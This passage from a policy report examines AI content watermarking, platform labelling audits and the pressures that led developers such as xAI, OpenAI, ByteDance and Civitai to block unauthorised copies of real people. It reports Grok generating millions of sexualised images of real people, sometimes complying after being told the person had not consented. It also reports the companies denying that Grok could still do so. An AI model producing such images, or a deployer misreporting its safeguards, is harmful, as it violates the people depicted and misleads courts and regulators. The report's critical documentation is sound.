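This is much higher than 38%, but these tools were all well known, and eight of ten comparable companies already marked their images in 2025. Nobody appears to have rechecked the smaller apps that had no marks.

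Companies can also sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on marking and labelling. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 in July. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Two signatories, Synthesia (video avatars) and Resemble AI (voice clones), sell copies of people directly. Companies that have not signed include xAI, Midjourney, Adobe, Amazon, ByteDance, Stability AI and Runway, as well as ElevenLabs, the best-known voice-cloning company, and HeyGen, Synthesia's main rival.

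In the table, "signed metadata" means a record of the file's origin with a cryptographic signature, which shows whether anyone has altered the record.

| Company | Signed the providers' part | Marks in 2025 | Marks in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed metadata | Signed metadata, watermark |
| Google | Yes | Metadata, watermark | Signed metadata, watermark, visible logo |
| Meta | Yes | Not tested | Metadata |
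| Runway | No | Signed metadata | Signed metadata, watermark |
| xAI | No | Metadata | Signed metadata |
| Adobe | No | Signed metadata, visible label | Signed metadata |
| ByteDance (CapCut) | No | Not tested | Signed metadata, visible label |
| Kuaishou (Kling) | No | Not tested | Metadata, visible label |
| Luma | No | Not tested | Visible label only |

Signing the code predicts little about how thoroughly a company marks its files. Runway has not signed, but it marks its files as thoroughly as OpenAI, which has signed. Meta may do better than the table suggests, because the researchers' tools could not read its own watermark.

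All five companies that appear in both tests were already marking images in 2025, although the AI Act had passed and they could anticipate its labelling duty. Since then, most of them have added a second or stronger kind of mark. This matters because a watermark, unlike metadata, can survive a screenshot.

### Did the law cause it?

The clearest evidence concerns text. OpenAI had built a text watermark but withheld it, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). On 5 October 2026, OpenAI introduced text watermarking in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act", according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic's text watermarks have no opt-out, and by November it had extended them to at least two models released before the Act's labelling duty began on 2 August, according to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026).

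A text watermark does not protect anyone's face or voice, but the episode shows that a company can have a working safeguard for years and use it only when a law requires it.

The law's influence on image labelling is less clear. OpenAI began adding signed metadata to images in 2024, and Google introduced its watermark voluntarily. OpenAI added watermarks to its images in May 2026 and to its audio on 31 July, two days before the EU duty began. A California AI transparency law took effect on the same day as the EU duty, so the timing does not show which law had more influence.

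There is hardly any evidence on whether labelling rules have changed voice-cloning products. The 2025 test covered only images, and the 2026 test covered only images and video. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that PatientDesk AI still had no audio watermark in November 2026, but that is only one company.

### Detectors that miss their own company's images

A watermark is useful only if somebody can detect it. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detection tools from thirteen large AI providers, including ElevenLabs, HeyGen and the song generator Suno. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, seven appeared to have none. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image made by the company's own AI.

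The EU deadline for older systems was still four months away, but the Californian law already applied to these companies. Some had also built detectors voluntarily. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, describes tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok and their limits. OpenAI's tool could not check video, and in July Reuters found that Meta's missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. On 2 December, when the last EU deadline passed, the former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson told EUobserver that the public still lacked effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*), though that article is about text.

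*Watermarks Without Verification* identifies a weakness in Article 50, which requires marks that software can detect but doesn't require independent testing of them. A company can therefore announce a watermark without giving outsiders the means to read it, so they have to trust the company's claim.

### What happens after upload

People will mostly see copied faces on social media, so the mark also has to survive the upload, and the platform has to act on it. Three tests in under a year show a rough trend.

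In October 2025 Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which labelled about a third of them. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

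In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube. After a day, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Share labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| YouTube | about half | 63% |
| X | not tested | 41% |

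Instagram's rise is too large to be an accident, but the two tests used different tools, and one changed label among YouTube's eight uploads would move its score by more than twelve points. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both carried signed metadata and a watermark. X missed everything from Meta, Adobe and CapCut. IPTC, the standards body behind one of the common metadata formats, noticed the same problem in March, when Instagram recognised some of Meta's images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not (*AI disclosure on social media*, 2026).

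The researchers then downloaded their posts wherever the platform allowed it. The platforms had removed most of the metadata, which other platforms rely on, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's detectors can read were still there. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. Someone who downloads a marked clip from Instagram and posts it elsewhere will therefore often post it without its metadata, even if they didn't try to remove it.

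Uploading an untouched file is also an easy test. To see how platforms handle ordinary posts, the team collected 10,722 in late August, mostly by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". They examined 500 by hand, including 400 from those searches. Platforms had labelled 14 of the 43 deepfakes (33%) found among the 400. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

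People who post deepfakes to deceive others have a reason to remove the marks or choose a tool that adds none, which may explain much of the gap between 61% and 33%. The researchers counted any realistic AI scene as a deepfake, including invented war footage, and judged only the picture. Their figures therefore do not show how often platforms label copies of real people, and they do not cover genuine videos with cloned voices.

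### China's labels and the Tang case

China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025, eleven months before the EU's, but nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of Chinese platforms. There are some signs of compliance. WeChat told users to declare any AI content they post, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In the September 2026 test, files from CapCut and Kling carried both a visible label and metadata, as the Chinese measures require, although some companies add visible logos mainly to sell subscriptions that remove them.

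The official figures, such as those for the February 2026 penalties, count punishments. They show that the regulator enforces the rule and that many people were breaking it, but not what share of AI content is labelled.

A platform that fears such a campaign has a reason to flag anything doubtful, and it will sometimes be wrong. Tang, a user of a Chinese platform, posted about 200 words on learning to drive during the holidays. The platform classified the post as unlabelled AI content, hid it and banned Tang for a day. After an appeal to the platform failed, Tang sued for breach of contract, denying any use of AI.

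*Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* (China IP Law Update, 2025) reports the Beijing Internet Court's reasoning. The judges accepted that users should label AI content truthfully, and that the platform could enforce its labelling rule because the rule was part of the user agreement. They said a user who denies using AI should normally offer some initial evidence. But people can rarely prove how they wrote a short post, so the platform had to give a reasonable explanation of its software's finding, and it lost because it did not.

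The court published the case nine days after the labelling measures took effect. Platforms make mistakes like this one when they have only their own detection software to rely on. The ruling requires a platform to explain its decision, which should also help a teacher whose genuine lesson is flagged as fake.

Platforms outside China often give users less opportunity to contest a label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' published rules, found that only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal when their human-made work is labelled as AI. YouTube has since started letting creators remove labels applied by its own detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

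### What a label does to viewers

Labels change what people believe, though by less than their supporters might hope. Fast Company Middle East describes a 2024 study in which labels on AI-manipulated media reduced belief in its claims. Words such as "manipulated" or "false" worked better than labels that only described how the content was made. The EU's "AI" icon is of the weaker kind. It also has to be neutral, because it must appear on a chief executive's authorised avatar as well as on a fake.

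Clark and Lewandowsky, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, ran the experiments most relevant to people whose likeness is copied. Participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, some after reading a warning that the video was fake. Most still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, as did people who said they had believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task explains part of this. If the effect is real, a label on the clip of the teacher would not undo the damage among parents who had watched it.

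Other studies in the same review found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI. This helps the person copied, because fewer people will share the clip, but it also gives the poster a reason to leave the label off.

### Tracing and removal

Supporters of marking can reply that, besides labelling a copy, a mark helps people find out where the copy came from and get it taken down. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) proposes treating such marks as evidence in court.

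If the stranger uses ChatGPT to make a fake photo of the teacher and posts it on Instagram, the metadata may disappear, but OpenAI's public checker should still find the watermark. That would disprove any claim that the photo is real. In the United States, a court could then order OpenAI to hand over what it knows about the account. In China, investigators could trace the user through the provider's records.

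Marks could also make removal easier. A platform can't compare every post with the teacher's face, but it could compare the posts that carry an AI marking. Some evidence suggests that platforms remove or demote the synthetic media they identify. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined the reports on moderation decisions that Instagram files under the Digital Services Act. About 9% of the reports from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned content tagged as synthetic media, and Instagram had removed or demoted nearly all of it. The reports do not show how much of that content copied real people, or whether Instagram found it through a marking.

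This is a good argument for watermarks, and a better one than the label itself provides. But watermarks help only if the tool adds a mark that survives, the company offers a detector that works, and somebody acts on the result. Even then, the mark shows only that AI made the photo, so the teacher still has to prove the lack of consent.

Someone who wants to copy a person's face or voice without a label can use a tool that adds no mark or run an open model on their own computer. If OpenAI's checker finds no mark, the result is inconclusive. Labelling may even leave the person copied worse off, because some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labelling some AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content without a label.

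## What has made developers block unauthorised copies of real people?

Adding a hidden watermark costs a developer little, but refusing to copy real people drives away paying customers. Even so, at least five developers, including xAI, OpenAI and ByteDance, introduced or tightened such refusals in 2025 and early 2026. None made its first change because of a court order. Regulators, relatives of people who had been copied, a union and payment companies were pressing them, often at the same time. The companies gave brief explanations or none, so the order of events is better evidence of why they acted.

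### Grok and the undressing of real people

On 29 December 2025 xAI launched an image-editing feature for its chatbot Grok, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). Grok has an account on Elon Musk's social network X, so a user could ask it there to undress the person in somebody else's photo, and the result would appear publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, about 190 a minute. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around New Year. According to Computer Weekly, it found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of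 those people appeared to be women.

Governments reacted quickly. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok, and California announced its own investigation on 14 January (PBS, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it’s illegal*). xAI had by then made a first, weaker change to image generation (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

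The main change came on 14 January, sixteen days after the launch and nine days after Ofcom's first contact. Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. xAI also limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers so it could hold people who abused the tool accountable.

The wording of the announcement suggests that law played a part. According to the German broadcaster DW, X also stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". If X had been worried only about its reputation, it would have had little reason to leave the function on elsewhere.

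Grok's public account no longer produced as many sexualized images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, but the chatbot still made them. Nine reporters tested it for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February 2026. Grok sometimes complied even when they told it that the person in the photo had not consented. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests, according to dev.ua's *Despite Musk’s promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*.

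This gap matches the limits of Ofcom's powers, as xAI's fixes were most thorough where Ofcom could act. The UK's Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but mostly leaves out images that a chatbot makes in a private conversation. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. But the public account was also the part that journalists and victims could see, so bad publicity alone might have produced the same gap.

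### An Amsterdam court checks the safeguards

The Dutch organisation Offlimits, which runs an expertise centre on online sexual abuse, decided that regulators were too slow. It sent xAI and X a formal demand on 4 February 2026 and then went to court in Amsterdam. xAI's lawyers argued that the company had introduced strict safeguards on 20 January.

On 9 March the companies wrote to Offlimits and categorically denied that Grok could still make such content. The same day, Offlimits uploaded a single photograph of a real person, and Grok produced a sexualised video without checking for consent.

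The judge ruled on 26 March, 50 days after the formal demand. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that the companies lost because they had not shown that their safeguards worked. xAI had also argued that the people typing the prompts were responsible. The judge rejected this because xAI designs and runs Grok and can prevent the images, whether or not the users are also liable.

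The court based its order on the GDPR for images in which Grok had undressed adults without their consent. It banned xAI from generating or distributing such images of people who live in the Netherlands, and banned X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as the violations continue.

The case avoided most of the difficulties that Yin, Lehrman and Sage faced. Dutch law let Offlimits sue to protect other people, so no victim had to come forward or pay a lawyer. Offlimits did not have to trace anonymous users, and it could test the product itself. A single successful test was enough to create reasonable doubt about the company's assurances.

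Each of the three defendants faced a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeyed, up to €10 million. At that rate, the hypothetical cloning firm would lose more in five days than it would spend on a serious consent check in a year. The chance of being caught would also be high, because the claimant can run the test again.

The court limited the ban to people living in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026), which was on the winning side, argues that the order applies worldwide in practice because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives.

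The ruling came 71 days after the January curbs, so it can't explain them. It addressed gaps in those curbs that regulators had not yet addressed. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but by 14 October it had not issued even a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, which was still undecided in early December.

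Ofcom did get X to fix one fault immediately, after telling it that some accounts could see pornography without an age check. The fault had nothing to do with likeness, but the case suggests that a regulator can get a change without a fine when it points to a specific problem that is easy to fix.

Regulation before launch had failed. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. X chose what to examine and judged the risks itself. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new ban on undressing tools when it had not enforced its existing rules.

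That criticism is fair for X. It is weaker for small undressing sites, which do not count as very large platforms and so have no such duty to assess risks.

### Sora 2 and two complaints

OpenAI released its video app Sora 2 by invitation at the start of October 2025. Its policy was to copy a person's voice or likeness only if that person had opted in, according to the joint statement in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). The app still produced videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not agreed or been paid.

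Cranston went to SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union. On 20 October, less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI, the union, Cranston, two large talent agencies and an association of agents published their joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional copies and said it had strengthened its guardrails. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* attributes the change to pressure from Cranston and others in Hollywood.

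The episode shows that a consent policy does little without a filter to enforce it. OpenAI's written rule was stricter than those of most cloning companies, but someone still had to notice the failures and complain, which a famous actor with a union and an agent was well placed to do.

Martin Luther King Jr.'s family also complained, and his daughter Bernice King objected publicly, after users made what OpenAI and the King estate called "disrespectful depictions" of him. By 17 October OpenAI had paused videos of King, as Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune. The company said there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but it announced stronger guardrails for such depictions.

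No court or regulator appears in either story. OpenAI had other reasons to settle. Agencies represent the performers whom a video company may later want to license, and a pause on one historical figure costs almost nothing. But the prospect of a law may have influenced the company. The union, the agencies and OpenAI also backed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law against unauthorised copies of a voice or likeness, according to The Decoder. A company that expects such a law has another reason to write its own rules first.

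There was little time to test OpenAI's promises. OpenAI was retreating from video by the time ByteDance added its rival model to the editing app CapCut in 2026, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Seedance 2.0 and a voice from a photograph

ByteDance opened its video generator Seedance 2.0 to testers on Saturday 7 February 2026. On Monday Pan published the video in which the model reproduced his voice from a photo. Sixth Tone reports that the model also recreated his office and generated a view of him from behind.

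By Tuesday, three days after the opening and one day after Pan's video, ByteDance had suspended the function and stopped testers from uploading photos of real people. Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason and interprets the change as pre-emptive risk control.

The deep synthesis provisions, which require a security assessment and a consent prompt, had been in force for three years when ByteDance released the function, so they did not prevent the mistake. The regulator's power to suspend a service may explain why ByteDance corrected it in a day, before any authority had publicly asked it to.

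The copyright dispute that halted Seedance 2.0's global launch in mid-March explains much less about the block on real people's photos, which was already a month old. Major studios had sent cease-and-desist letters, and ByteDance's engineers then worked on safeguards against further infringements, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026). When the model later reached CapCut, it rejected uploaded images that contained real faces or copyrighted characters.

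Blocking every real face protects people who are not famous, such as the teacher, whose photo a filter for famous faces would let through. It also stops people from animating photos of themselves, unless ByteDance gives them a way to prove who they are.

### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai is a website where people share AI models, including small add-ons that teach an image generator to draw a particular person. It once let users offer "bounties" in a virtual currency for an add-on that would copy someone they named. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one bounty for a copy of a private person with almost no presence online.

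404 Media reported repeatedly that people were using Civitai to make sexual images without consent, but the site kept the add-ons. Payment processors, the companies that handle its card sales, then put pressure on Civitai, which at first responded by making content based on real people harder to find and to earn money from.

On Monday 19 May 2025, Civitai announced that it would stop taking card payments that Friday, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On Thursday it announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), calls the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and sets the end of that week as the deadline. The policy covers celebrities and private individuals, and both sexual and non-sexual images.

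In its notice, Civitai named only its payment partners as the reason for the deadline, and few developers have stated a cause so plainly. Civitai also pointed to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images had become law that Monday. The payment companies may have worried about those laws too.

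The clause on tools in Tennessee's ELVIS Act seems to cover an add-on trained to imitate one person, and it had been in force for almost eleven months when Civitai acted. Civitai apparently didn't see the risk of a lawsuit in Tennessee as a reason to remove the add-ons, but losing its card payments led it to change its policy within a week.

Another site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted models of celebrities and also blamed payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes these companies as having the final say over what people can easily make available online. This is a problem because someone who had uploaded a model of their own face lost it as well, and a payment company, unlike a court, doesn't have to give reasons or hear an appeal.

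Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban therefore made copying people less convenient, but anyone who knew where to find the models could still do it.

### Voice cloning and the tick box

ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo were the four voice-cloning products that relied on a tick box in the March 2025 test by Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). The tester used existing audio of one of the organisation's employees.

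Descript and Resemble AI did somewhat better, but Consumer Reports found that Descript's recorded consent statement was easy to get round. Consumer Reports says it took the results to the US Senate and recommended there that companies require a spoken consent script and collect identifying information from customers who make clones.

The test attracted national coverage but seems to have changed little. The Consumer Federation of America alleged in a 2026 complaint to regulators that Speechify still let users clone a voice after ticking one box. Lovo went bankrupt that year while fighting Lehrman and Sage's lawsuit.

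ElevenLabs reacted faster when the voice belonged to a president. In January 2024, automated calls in a cloned voice of Joe Biden, reportedly made with the company's software, urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. ElevenLabs banned the account and introduced "no-go voices", a block on cloning the voices of candidates in major elections, starting with the United States and Britain. A year later, Consumer Reports could still clone its own employee's voice on the service.

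Two audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs in 2024, alleging that it had copied their voices. The parties settled, so no judge decided what the company owed them, and other narrators have no ruling to rely on.

Voice companies may have escaped stronger pressure because people rarely know which tool made a clip. Grok posted its images under its own name, so everyone could see which product had made them. A phone call with a cloned voice doesn't identify the tool, and a parent who loses money to a fraudster will blame the fraudster rather than the voice company.

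### AI characters and a date in July

Chinese firms reacted quickly to the deadline set by China's rules on AI services that imitate human companions. Five agencies published the rules in April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. Kiryanov (2026), in *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ*, reports that ByteDance chose that day to end a function in its Doubao chatbot for creating custom AI characters. Alibaba announced a similar change to its Qwen service, and Tencent had already removed the function from its chatbot, Yuanbao.

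Three of China's largest technology companies withdrew the same function within about three months of the new rules' publication, before the agencies could have punished anyone under them. The companies described the withdrawals as feature updates, but the timing makes that hard to believe.

The rules are mainly about emotional manipulation, dependence and the protection of children, so this is evidence about speed, not likeness. There is some overlap, because a character that users design can be a copy of a real person, as the virtual He was. The rules also require providers to prevent deepfakes and not to mislead users about whom they are talking to.

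The companies stopped letting users design characters, although the rules do not forbid it. Providers must assess their services, keep logs and make clear that the user is talking to a machine. It is cheaper to remove the function than to supervise every character, so people who had invented a harmless companion lost it too.

Deadlines work on companies that have an office, a filing number and other products to protect. The EU's ban on intimate-image tools also had a known date, but most of the undressing sites that Mantzarlis checked ignored it.

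### The cases compared

| Who applied the pressure | Developer | What changed | How long it took | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and governments | xAI (Grok) | Blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing | 16 days after launch | Preventing abuse and obeying local law |
| Court, at the request of Offlimits | xAI (Grok) | Judge ordered an end to undressing people in the Netherlands | 50 days after the formal demand | xAI said its safeguards already worked |
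| Regulators, through a dated rule | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | Removed user-made AI characters | About three months after publication | Feature update |
| Publicity, with a regulator able to suspend the service | ByteDance (Seedance 2.0) | Barred photos of real people and suspended the face-to-voice function | One day after Pan's video | None |
| Family of the person copied | OpenAI (Sora 2) | Paused videos of King | Under three weeks after release | Disrespectful depictions |
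| Actor, union and agencies | OpenAI (Sora 2) | Strengthened guardrails on voice and likeness | Under three weeks after release | Copies of Cranston were unintentional |
| Payment companies | Civitai | Removed all models and images of real people | Three days after announcing the loss of card payments | Requirement of new payment partners |
| Consumer organisation's test | Speechify | Apparently nothing, since users could still clone a voice after ticking a box in 2026 | No change | None |

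The times are only roughly comparable because some are measured from a product's launch and others from a complaint or an announcement, but that alone cannot explain a difference between days and months.

### Publicity, unions and money

Publicity seems to make developers block unauthorised copies when it reaches somebody who can do the company immediate damage. In Grok's case that was a government with the power to block the service, and in Civitai's it was a payment processor. Publicity alone does not always explain the change better than the law does, even though journalists or users exposed the problem in nearly every case. Civitai did not change in response to repeated reports by 404 Media, nor did Speechify after a critical test by a well-known consumer organisation.

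How soon a developer would lose money mattered more than how much it might lose. Ofcom's maximum fine for X would be far larger than anything Civitai could have lost in card sales. But X could expect the investigation to take months and might never pay, while Civitai knew what day its card payments would stop.

OpenAI is an exception, because nobody was about to cut it off. It probably moved quickly because the change was easy. It already had an opt-in policy and a filter, so it had only to improve them for Cranston and pause one name for King. Unions and agencies can also reward a developer with licences, which no regulator can do. But their influence covers only their own members and clients, so it doesn't help the teacher, who has no agent.

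Copyright affected what ByteDance sold abroad more than any law on faces did, since the company shelved the launch after the studios sent their letters. The letters probably helped actors only indirectly. A filter that blocks a studio's characters will also block some copies of the actors who play them, but a studio has no reason to insist on protecting people it doesn't employ.

The source of the pressure also affected who was protected. Complaints by or about famous people led to narrow protection, such as the pause on King and ElevenLabs' list of election candidates. Civitai and ByteDance instead refused all real people. Neither a payment company nor a large Chinese platform can check thousands of uploads for consent, so a complete refusal was the simplest safe option. Complete refusals protect the teacher best, but they also block the largest number of lawful uses.

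### Famous victims and visible failures

There are few cases, and in most of them developers faced several pressures at once. In the nine days between Ofcom's first contact with xAI and the company's main change, two countries blocked Grok, California prepared an investigation and newspapers around the world covered the story. Nobody outside xAI can say which of these led to the change. Finding out would take an internal document, which discovery in a US lawsuit might produce.

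Companies also have reasons to misdescribe their motives. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would rather announce a feature update than admit that they acted out of fear of a regulator. Civitai had a reason to blame the payment companies, because its users were angry about losing their models. Its account fits the dates, and that is a better reason to believe it than the company's own notice.

The cases that reach the news also involve unusual victims. Cranston, King and Pan could each attract attention within days, and the Grok scandal did so because of its scale. If a stranger clones one teacher's voice, journalists probably won't write about it, whether the provider deletes the clone after a complaint or ignores the complaint. Private complaints may work much better or much worse than the public ones.

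This evidence also leaves out developers who never allowed the copies. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused requests that Grok accepted, and their makers had built in those refusals without facing a similar scandal over sexualised images. Those companies have other products and business customers to protect, and they may also have been following the law. Comparing them with xAI would show more about what makes developers careful than listing more emergencies. The comparison would require records of the companies' decisions before launch, which regulators in Britain and the EU can demand but seldom publish.

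## Do different rules lead to different products?

xAI's main fix for Grok in January 2026 depended partly on where the user was, because X blocked images of real people in underwear only in places where such images are illegal. Civitai, by contrast, removed its models of real people for users everywhere. If most companies act like Civitai, a strict rule in one large market can protect people in the rest of the world. If most act like xAI, a user in a country with no such rule can still undress a woman in Amsterdam.

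### Two predictions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the first outcome the Brussels effect. In the 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford argues that companies apply one market's rules worldwide when all of these conditions hold:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its regulators have the skill and the legal powers to enforce the rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
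- The rules attach to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Making one product for every market is cheaper than making several.

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argue the opposite in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). They say governments can impose national rules online, partly because companies can work out where most users are. In one of their examples, a French court ordered Yahoo in 2000 to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo later dropped most of those items for everyone, though it denied that the French case was the reason.

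For copies of faces and voices, the EU clearly meets Bradford's first condition, a large market, but only part of the third, strict rules. Few AI companies would give up 450 million customers, but the AI Act requires only a label for most copies. The EU could therefore lead companies to adopt labels in other markets and, since 2 December, to follow its ban on intimate-image tools there too. It has less to spread on consent, for which it relies on data protection law and national personality rights. China requires separate consent, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Chinese rules barely affect what they build.

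The last condition depends on where a company puts the safeguard. It can switch a prompt filter on or off for each country by checking the user's internet address, but it would need to keep two models to do the same with a refusal trained into the model.

A law that protects the person copied is harder to confine to one country than a law about what local users may do. Grok can estimate where a user is but not where the woman in a photo lives, so the simplest way to obey the Amsterdam court's order is to refuse everyone.

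### What companies have done

Companies seldom publish a list of what they switch off in each country, so the evidence comes from a few products.

| Product | Safeguard | Does it vary by place? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Blocks on sexualised images of real people | Yes, some apply only where the images are illegal |
| OpenAI's text tools | Watermark in the text | Yes, OpenAI introduced it in the EU |
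| OpenAI's image tools | Signed metadata and a watermark | Apparently not |
| Seedance 2.0 | Refuses photos of real people | Apparently not, since the version in CapCut refuses them too |
| CapCut and Kling | Visible label and metadata | Apparently not, since researchers in Europe found both |
| Meta's face filters | Switched off in 2022 | Yes, only in Illinois and Texas |

OpenAI's image and text watermarks suggest that a watermark's effect on users matters as much as the technology. Hardly anyone notices a watermark hidden in a picture, so OpenAI has little reason to leave it out anywhere. Some customers don't want others to know that AI wrote their text, which gives OpenAI a reason to add a text watermark only where the law requires it.

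A company may also offer different versions of a product within one country, as Meta did with its face filters. Illinois and Texas restrict how companies collect data about faces. In May 2022 Meta turned off some face effects on Instagram and Facebook in those two states but not in the others.

ByteDance could easily sell different products, because it already runs separate video apps, Jimeng for Chinese users and Dreamina for users abroad. But it refused photos of real people both in China and on CapCut. The visible labels on files from CapCut and Kling may reflect a Chinese rule being applied abroad, since EU law requires providers to add only a hidden mark.

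Consent checks vary more by company than by country, because a tick box is probably enough in both China and Tennessee, and the EU's AI Act does not require even that. Identity checks differ more between countries, since Chinese services must include them and most voice apps elsewhere do not.

### How far each law reaches

| | When it covers a foreign company | What the authorities can do if the company ignores them |
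|---|---|---|
| China | It offers the service to the public in mainland China, or processes the data of people there in order to sell to them | Block the service |
| EU | It offers the system in the EU, or people use the system's output there | Fine the company, order the product off the market and press app stores |
| US states | A court accepts that it has power over the company and that the state's law applies | Collect damages from whatever the company owns in the United States |

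On paper, the EU's rules reach furthest. An agency in Texas that makes an AI advert for French television has to label it, even if neither the agency nor its software company has an office in Europe. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The Amsterdam ruling shows that EU rules can be enforced against a company like X, which has European users and income to lose.

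In the United States, a Nashville singer who sues a foreign app must first show that the app has enough ties to Tennessee, and then that Tennessee's law applies. Whether Tennessee's law applies is also an open question in the Presley suit against Suno.

Open-weight models weaken all of these laws because most safeguards are built into the service, not the model. Someone who downloads a Qwen model gets none of the safeguards that China requires in Alibaba's own app, and Chinese rules don't cover a site that runs the model for foreign users. The EU ban does cover a nudifier site that runs the model, but the site's operator may be anonymous.

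Foreign apps are difficult to regulate for a simpler reason. Some operators have no office or assets for a regulator to seize and don't care about their reputation. This is also why Bradford's fourth condition fails here. European users stay where they are, but a site can move to a new address in a day, and users can hide their location to reach a blocked site. Pressure on app stores, advertising networks and card companies, many of them American, may therefore be more effective than another statute.

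### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The United States has one national rule for intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also remove copies, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026).

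The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The person in the picture pays nothing and doesn't need to know who posted it. But they cannot sue under the Act if the platform does nothing, so they depend on the FTC. The duty covers only platforms that carry users' posts, so a nudifier site that sends the picture only to the person who ordered it probably doesn't have to remove anything.

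The day after the duty began, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims can report a platform that misses the deadline. By early December, the FTC does not appear to have announced any penalties or released figures on how often platforms meet the deadline. Six months is a short time for a federal agency to bring a case, but without those figures nobody outside the platforms can tell whether the warnings worked.

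### What the NO FAKES Act would add

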